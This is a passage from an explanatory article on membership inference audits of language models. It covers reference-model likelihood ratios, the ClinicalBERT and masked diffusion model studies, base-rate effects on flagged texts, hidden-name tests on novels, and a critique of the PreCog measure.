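The AUC (area under the curve) summarises a test's performance across all cut-offs. It is the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. In the example above, two members and two non-members make four pairs. If the probability is the score, the member scores higher in three pairs and lower in one (0.02 against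 0.95), so the AUC is 0.75.

### Comparing with a reference model

A reference model is a second model trained on similar text but not on the text in question, so its probabilities show how predictable that text is to a model that hasn't seen it. Suppose the reference model gives "condition" 0.95 and "ferrets" 0.001. The tested model's probability for "ferrets" in the training note is then 20 times the reference model's, while the two models give "condition" in the unseen note the same probability, a ratio of 1. Ranking the notes by this ratio puts both members above both non-members.

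Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, tested the idea on ClinicalBERT, a BERT-type model trained on hospital notes about 46,520 patients. Their score is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the text is under the model being audited (the target) than under the reference model. As a formula,

score(text) = log [ p(text, target model) / p(text, reference model) ].

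They invert the fraction, so in their version a low score suggests that the text was in the training data. The comparison removes the effect of what any model would have learned from similar text, much as masking the subject removed the influence of the sentence frame.

A masked model's predictions don't define p(text), so Mireshghallah and colleagues used a substitute score. They hid a random 15% of a text's tokens, added up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens, and averaged the totals over several random choices. Converting this score to a true log-probability would require subtracting a constant that nobody can compute, but a model's constant is the same for all texts, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking.

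The table compares this score with the target model's loss alone. The non-members were notes the researchers had kept out of training, from the same hospital collection as the training notes. The reference model had trained on PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

| | Loss alone | With the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.662 | 0.900 |
| Members detected at a 10% false positive rate | 15.6% | 79.2% |
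| AUC, passages of only 10 to 20 tokens | 0.516 | 0.830 |
| AUC, all of a patient's notes together | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| AUC, patient's name added to each training passage | 0.561 | 0.960 |

Earlier studies relied on loss and found little or no sign that masked models reveal their training data. The first two rows suggest that their test was too weak to detect it. The third row is more relevant to reading a single curve, because loss alone was barely better than chance with 10 to 20 tokens, and one masked position provides even less evidence.

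The last row comes from a version of the model in which every training passage began with the patient's name. Names are close to random, so they made the training passages harder to predict, and the average loss on them rose from 1.61 to 2.14. To keep false positives at 10%, the loss test could flag only passages with a loss below 1.32, so it missed most of the members, which is the ferret problem in real data. The ratio test improved because the reference model gave the names even lower probabilities than the target did. Part of that improvement may be artificial, because the non-members had no names in front. A model trained on passages that start with names would give a name in that position a higher probability even in a passage it had not been trained on.

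Mireshghallah and colleagues also looked for features shared by the training passages that their test detected. The most useful feature was the number of symbols such as asterisks and hyphens, and including rare tokens helped a little further. This fits the invented example, since training can raise probabilities most in unusual text.

#### Choosing the reference model and the non-members

The reference model should be trained on text similar to the text being tested. A model trained only on encyclopedia articles may give the stock phrases of a hospital note as low a probability as the ferrets. The ratio would then be high for every note, whether or not it was in the training data. When Mireshghallah and colleagues replaced the PubMed model with ordinary BERT, the AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.883 and the detection rate from 79.2% to 71.5%. Both figures are still far above those for loss alone,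 so even a poorly matched reference removed much of the problem in this case.

The choice of non-members can distort a result more than the choice of reference. When the non-members came from a different collection of medical notes, the AUC for loss alone rose from 0.662 to 0.812, with the same model and members. Some of the 0.812 must have come from differences between the two collections rather than from membership. The ratio test's AUC hardly changed (0.881).

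### What a positive result means

The detection rate tells us how often the test flags a member. An auditor with a flagged text wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the text is a member. The answer depends on how many of the candidate texts were in the training data to begin with. Take 10,000 candidates and the rates that Mireshghallah and colleagues measured:

| | Half were in training | 1% were in training |
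|---|---|---|
| Members among the candidates | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-members flagged (10%) | 500 | 990 |
| Members flagged by loss alone (15.6%) | 780 | 16 |
| Members flagged with the reference model (79.2%) | 3,960 | 79 |
| Chance that a flagged text is a member, loss alone | 61% | 1.6% |
| Chance that a flagged text is a member, reference model | 89% | 7.4% |

The researchers tested equal numbers of members and non-members, and the figures they report, 61.2% and 88.9%, agree with the calculation for that case. In the right-hand column, the better test still produces more than 12 false alarms for each member it correctly identifies, because there are 99 times as many non-members.

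Working in odds gives the same answer. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. That ratio is 1.56 for loss alone and 7.92 with the reference model, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.6 to 99 and 8 to 99, respectively.

To bring those odds up to even, a test needs a true positive rate 99 times its false positive rate. A test with a 1% false positive rate would have to detect 99% of the members. Recent audits therefore report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% or 0.1%, as well as the AUC. At a 1% false positive rate, the ratio test detected 51 times as many members as loss alone, so loss alone can have detected no more than about 2% of them.

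An auditor rarely knows what share of the candidate texts were in the training data, but usually has a rough idea. For example, the starting odds should be much higher for a file that the developer is known to have bought than for a random paragraph from the web.

### Audits of masked diffusion models

In 2026 several researchers ran membership tests on masked diffusion models. All of them tested for fine-tuning data and could compare the fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning. The texts came from six sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub, and physics and mathematics papers on arXiv.

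#### Loss at several masking rates

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Shailesh K (2026) fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters for five epochs on 1,000 texts from one source at a time. Shailesh K then masked 5%, 20%, 35% and 50% of each candidate text and recorded 46 measurements, including the loss at each rate and the entropy of the predictions. A classifier was trained on these measurements to separate texts that were in the fine-tuning data from texts that were not.

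Using several masking rates should help distinguish memorised text from text that is just predictable. A formulaic sentence is easy to complete when one word is missing but hard when half the words are, unless the model has memorised it.

| Evidence used | AUC, average over six sources |
|---|---|
| One overall loss | 0.67 |
| Losses at the four masking rates | 0.774 |
| Entropies at the four masking rates | 0.655 |
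| All 46 measurements | 0.878 |

The single loss gave an AUC of 0.647 to 0.705, depending on the source. Entropy alone did about as well, so sharper curves are associated with membership, but only loosely. Removing the entropies from the full set lowered the AUC by only 0.043, while removing the four losses lowered it by 0.130. Attention measurements, which show which tokens the network draws on for each prediction, added almost nothing.

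At a 1% false positive rate, the full set of measurements detected 27.4% of members on average. If 1% of the candidates were members, about 22% of flagged texts would be members, three times the figure for the medical notes.

A check that Shailesh K ran before the audit shows how much of a rise in probability can come from learning a style. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on members by 2.19 to 2.75 nats. It also lowered the loss on non-members, which came from the same source but were not used in training, by 1.39 to 2.12 nats, because the model had learned what such texts look like. Without other unseen texts as a baseline, anyone who compared the non-members' probabilities before and after fine-tuning could easily have mistaken them for members.

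The AUC of 0.878 comes from one small model and small fine-tuning sets, and the study provides no evidence about pretraining. The classifier was also trained on texts already labelled as members or non-members of the same fine-tuning set, which an outside auditor wouldn't normally have. These labels helped little, since the AUC was still 0.858 when the classifier was trained on three other models that the auditor had fine-tuned. The number of passes mattered more. In a trial run with 300 texts and 15 passes, the AUC reached 0.989.

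#### Where the evidence is

Loss alone did even worse on larger models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-Tuned Diffusion Language Models*, got AUCs of 0.495 to 0.502 on Wikipedia, PubMed Central and general web text with a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA. For each text, they also drew 100 random masks and recorded how far the target model's loss was below the reference model's. Changing the mask moved this difference by about 0.10, whereas members and non-members differed by only about 0.06 on average, so the same text can look like a member under one mask and a non-member under another. Their own test combines many masks, from sparse to dense, and counts how often the target beats the reference on small groups of tokens, so that a few extreme tokens can't decide the outcome.

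Jun and No (2026) asked in *JUMP* which positions in a text are worth masking. They fine-tuned LLaDA on Wikipedia articles and masked one token at a time. Fine-tuning had raised the right token's probability much more in texts from the fine-tuning data than in other texts at positions where the reference model was least confident of that token. The difference was much smaller at random positions and at those where the reference model was most confident.

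Positions where the model has a sharp peak on the right word are among the least useful for detecting whether a text was in the training data. If a reference model already gives the word a probability of 0.99, training on the sentence can raise that to 1 at most, a gain of 0.015 bits. A word at 0.001 can gain up to about 10 bits. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in next-word models. It finds that the most useful positions are those where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, because where it is right, the original model has usually given the word a high probability too.

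Jun and No built one test that compares the target with the reference model at the low-confidence positions, and another that uses only the target. The second test leaves out positions where the right word has more than 0.99 and scores the others by

log p(word) + entropy.

Adding the entropy to a word's log probability shows how far that log probability is above or below the average expected from the model's own predictions. In the example curve with eight equally likely tokens, the entropy is 3 bits, so each token scores −3 + 3 = 0 bits. The curve with a favourite at 1/2 and sixteen other tokens at 1/32 also has 3 bits of entropy, but its favourite scores −1 + 3 = 2 bits and each of the others scores −5 + 3 = −2 bits. A word that stands out like this favourite from an otherwise uncertain prediction might be evidence that the text was in the training data, whereas a word at 1/8 on the level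 curve is not.

| Score | LLaDA | Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability, near-certain positions left out | 0.585 | 0.645 |
| The same plus entropy | 0.609 | 0.638 |
| With the reference model | 0.902 | 0.942 |

These are AUCs averaged over the six sources. Entropy helped slightly on LLaDA and hurt slightly on Dream. Comparison with a reference model helped far more than anything Jun and No extracted from the target's own distributions. They also found that the test was weaker after fewer passes through the fine-tuning data, with an AUC of 0.73 after two passes.

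Their figures for very low false positive rates need care, as they point out. Each source has only 1,000 non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% means one text was wrongly classified as a member.

### Text from pretraining

Questions about exposure usually concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model reads most of its text, and the evidence there is much weaker. *Gap-K%* (2026) gives two reasons why pretraining data is harder to detect. The model sees each text only a few times among a huge number of others, and an auditor without access to similar data can't train a suitable reference model.

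Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, removed the second obstacle to see how much the first matters. They trained more than 4,000 next-word models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. For each audit they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the collection. About half the reference models were therefore trained on any given text, so the loss on that text could be measured both for models trained on it and for models that weren't.

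Even so, for models trained on their text only once, as large models commonly are, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise steadily with size. It was 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. More references helped up to a point, but going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Repetition raised the AUC from 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its whole dataset to 0.744 for the same model trained twice on half of the data.

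These results don't transfer directly to BERT, because it was trained for about 40 passes over its text, which could make that text easier to detect than a single-pass model's training data. But an auditor would still need a well-matched reference model, and nearly every BERT-type model of that period was also trained on Wikipedia.

Some published tests on pretrained next-word models report AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that these scores are unreliable because the tests used older texts as members and texts from after the model's training as non-members. Newer texts differ in topic and vocabulary, so a test can score well just by separating old texts from new ones. Loss likewise seemed to work better on the medical notes when the non-members came from another collection. When members and non-members come from the same source and period, the same kinds of tests often do barely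 better than guessing.

### Hidden names in novels

Another way to deal with predictability is to hide words that nobody could predict from the context. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) does this with the names of characters in 571 works of fiction. It uses 100 passages from each book, each 40 to 60 tokens long, with one character's name hidden and no other person or place named. In one passage from *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go to their farm to plant yams, and the hidden name is "Okonkwo". One of the researchers scored 0% on the test without looking anything up, and answering "Mary" every time scores 0.6%.

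GPT-4, a next-word model, got 98% for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% for the first Harry Potter novel. BERT, which saw the passage with a mask in place of the name, scored close to zero on nearly every book. Its highest scores include these:

| Novel | BERT's score |
|---|---|
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 13% |
| *Outlander* | 7% |
| *The Lost Symbol* | 5% |
| *Inferno* | 4% |

The researchers then searched a public copy of BookCorpus, the book collection on which BERT trained. Its creators had described it as free books by unpublished authors, but it contained *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Outlander* and *The Lost Symbol*. BERT's scores had led to a discovery about its training data that a text search could confirm, which makes this unusually strong evidence from a model's output.

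A score is evidence that a book was in the training data only if luck is unlikely to produce it. Suppose BERT had a 0.6% chance of guessing each name by luck. In 100 passages, it would get three or more right about 2% of the time, or for about 13 of the 571 books. Scores of 3%, such as BERT's for *Casino Royale*, are therefore no evidence. BERT would get four or more right by luck for about two books, and seven or more for practically none. Its 13% for *Fifty Shades of Grey* is far higher than this kind of luck would explain, but the calculation ignores the fact that some names are easier to guess than others.

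*ANIMASK* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters. It used the hidden-name test and four others to check that the stories in a role-play benchmark were new to six models. A manual review of every warning found no memorised texts. Some warnings came from names that are easy to guess, and one story was replaced because any model could guess its names. Chang and colleagues found a related bias in GPT-4 and ChatGPT, whose wrong answers favoured names from books they had memorised over names from books they hadn't. A model could therefore score above zero on an unfamiliar book that shares a character's name with a famous one. As with invented names for birthplaces, one control is to hide the same names in newly written passages and measure how often the model guesses them.

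*OWL* (2025) adds a different control by shuffling the words of each passage. If a model still predicts the name, its answer can't depend on the original word order, and the vocabulary alone may be enough to identify the book.

#### What the scores can establish

A high score is good evidence that a model knows the passages, but weaker evidence that the whole book was in the training data, because passages also circulate as quotations. Chang and colleagues searched the web for exact strings from the novels and found them in reviews, study guides and flashcards. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results. The researchers do not claim that this is cause and effect, since a popular book is both copied and quoted more. They also say that nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether the books themselves were in GPT-4's training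 data.

A low score is only weak evidence that a book was absent from the training data. *The Lost Symbol* was in the public copy of BookCorpus, yet BERT missed 95% of its hidden names. The test format also puts BERT at a disadvantage when the tokenizer splits a name into several tokens, as it almost certainly does with "Okonkwo". "Alice" and "Emma" don't have this problem, but BERT also scored 0% on those characters' novels.

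The test is useful for auditing whole books because it combines results from 100 passages. The model could guess a single masked name correctly by luck, even if it gave that name a very high probability.

### PreCog: predictability under the name of memory

Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and Zanzotto (2023), in *PreCog*, proposed a measure of how well BERT's pretraining covers a sentence. It masks each token in turn and counts how often the right token is among BERT's 100 most probable:

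PreCog = tokens found in the top 100 / all tokens in the sentence.

If nine of a sentence's ten tokens are among BERT's top 100 predictions, the sentence scores 0.9. The score depends only on rank, so a token with a probability of 0.95 counts the same as one ranked 100th with a probability of 0.0005.

Ranaldi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the GLUE tasks and sorted the test examples into five groups by PreCog score. Accuracy rose with the score, with a correlation of 0.97 across the five groups. On film reviews, for instance, BERT correctly judged 97.0% of the examples with scores above 0.8 and 91.8% of the rest. They conclude that BERT does better on sentences it has at least partly seen, and that memorising examples is an important part of its success.

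The correlation supports the narrower claim that BERT classifies a sentence better when it can predict the sentence's words. It comes from five averages, so it is weak evidence about single sentences. A simpler measure, the share of a sentence's words that are in BERT's vocabulary, reached 0.90 on the same test and involves no prediction.

PreCog can't distinguish sentences that were in the training data from sentences that are easy to predict. "She unlocked the front door with her key" would probably score near 1 either way, because each word fits its context and only has to be among the model's top 100 predictions. PreCog has no reference model, and it counts every token, including the articles and punctuation that any model predicts. Ranaldi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the scores with BERT's training examples. Such a comparison would need equally difficult sentences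 from inside and outside the training text. If both groups had the same PreCog scores, the measure would be tracking how ordinary a sentence is.
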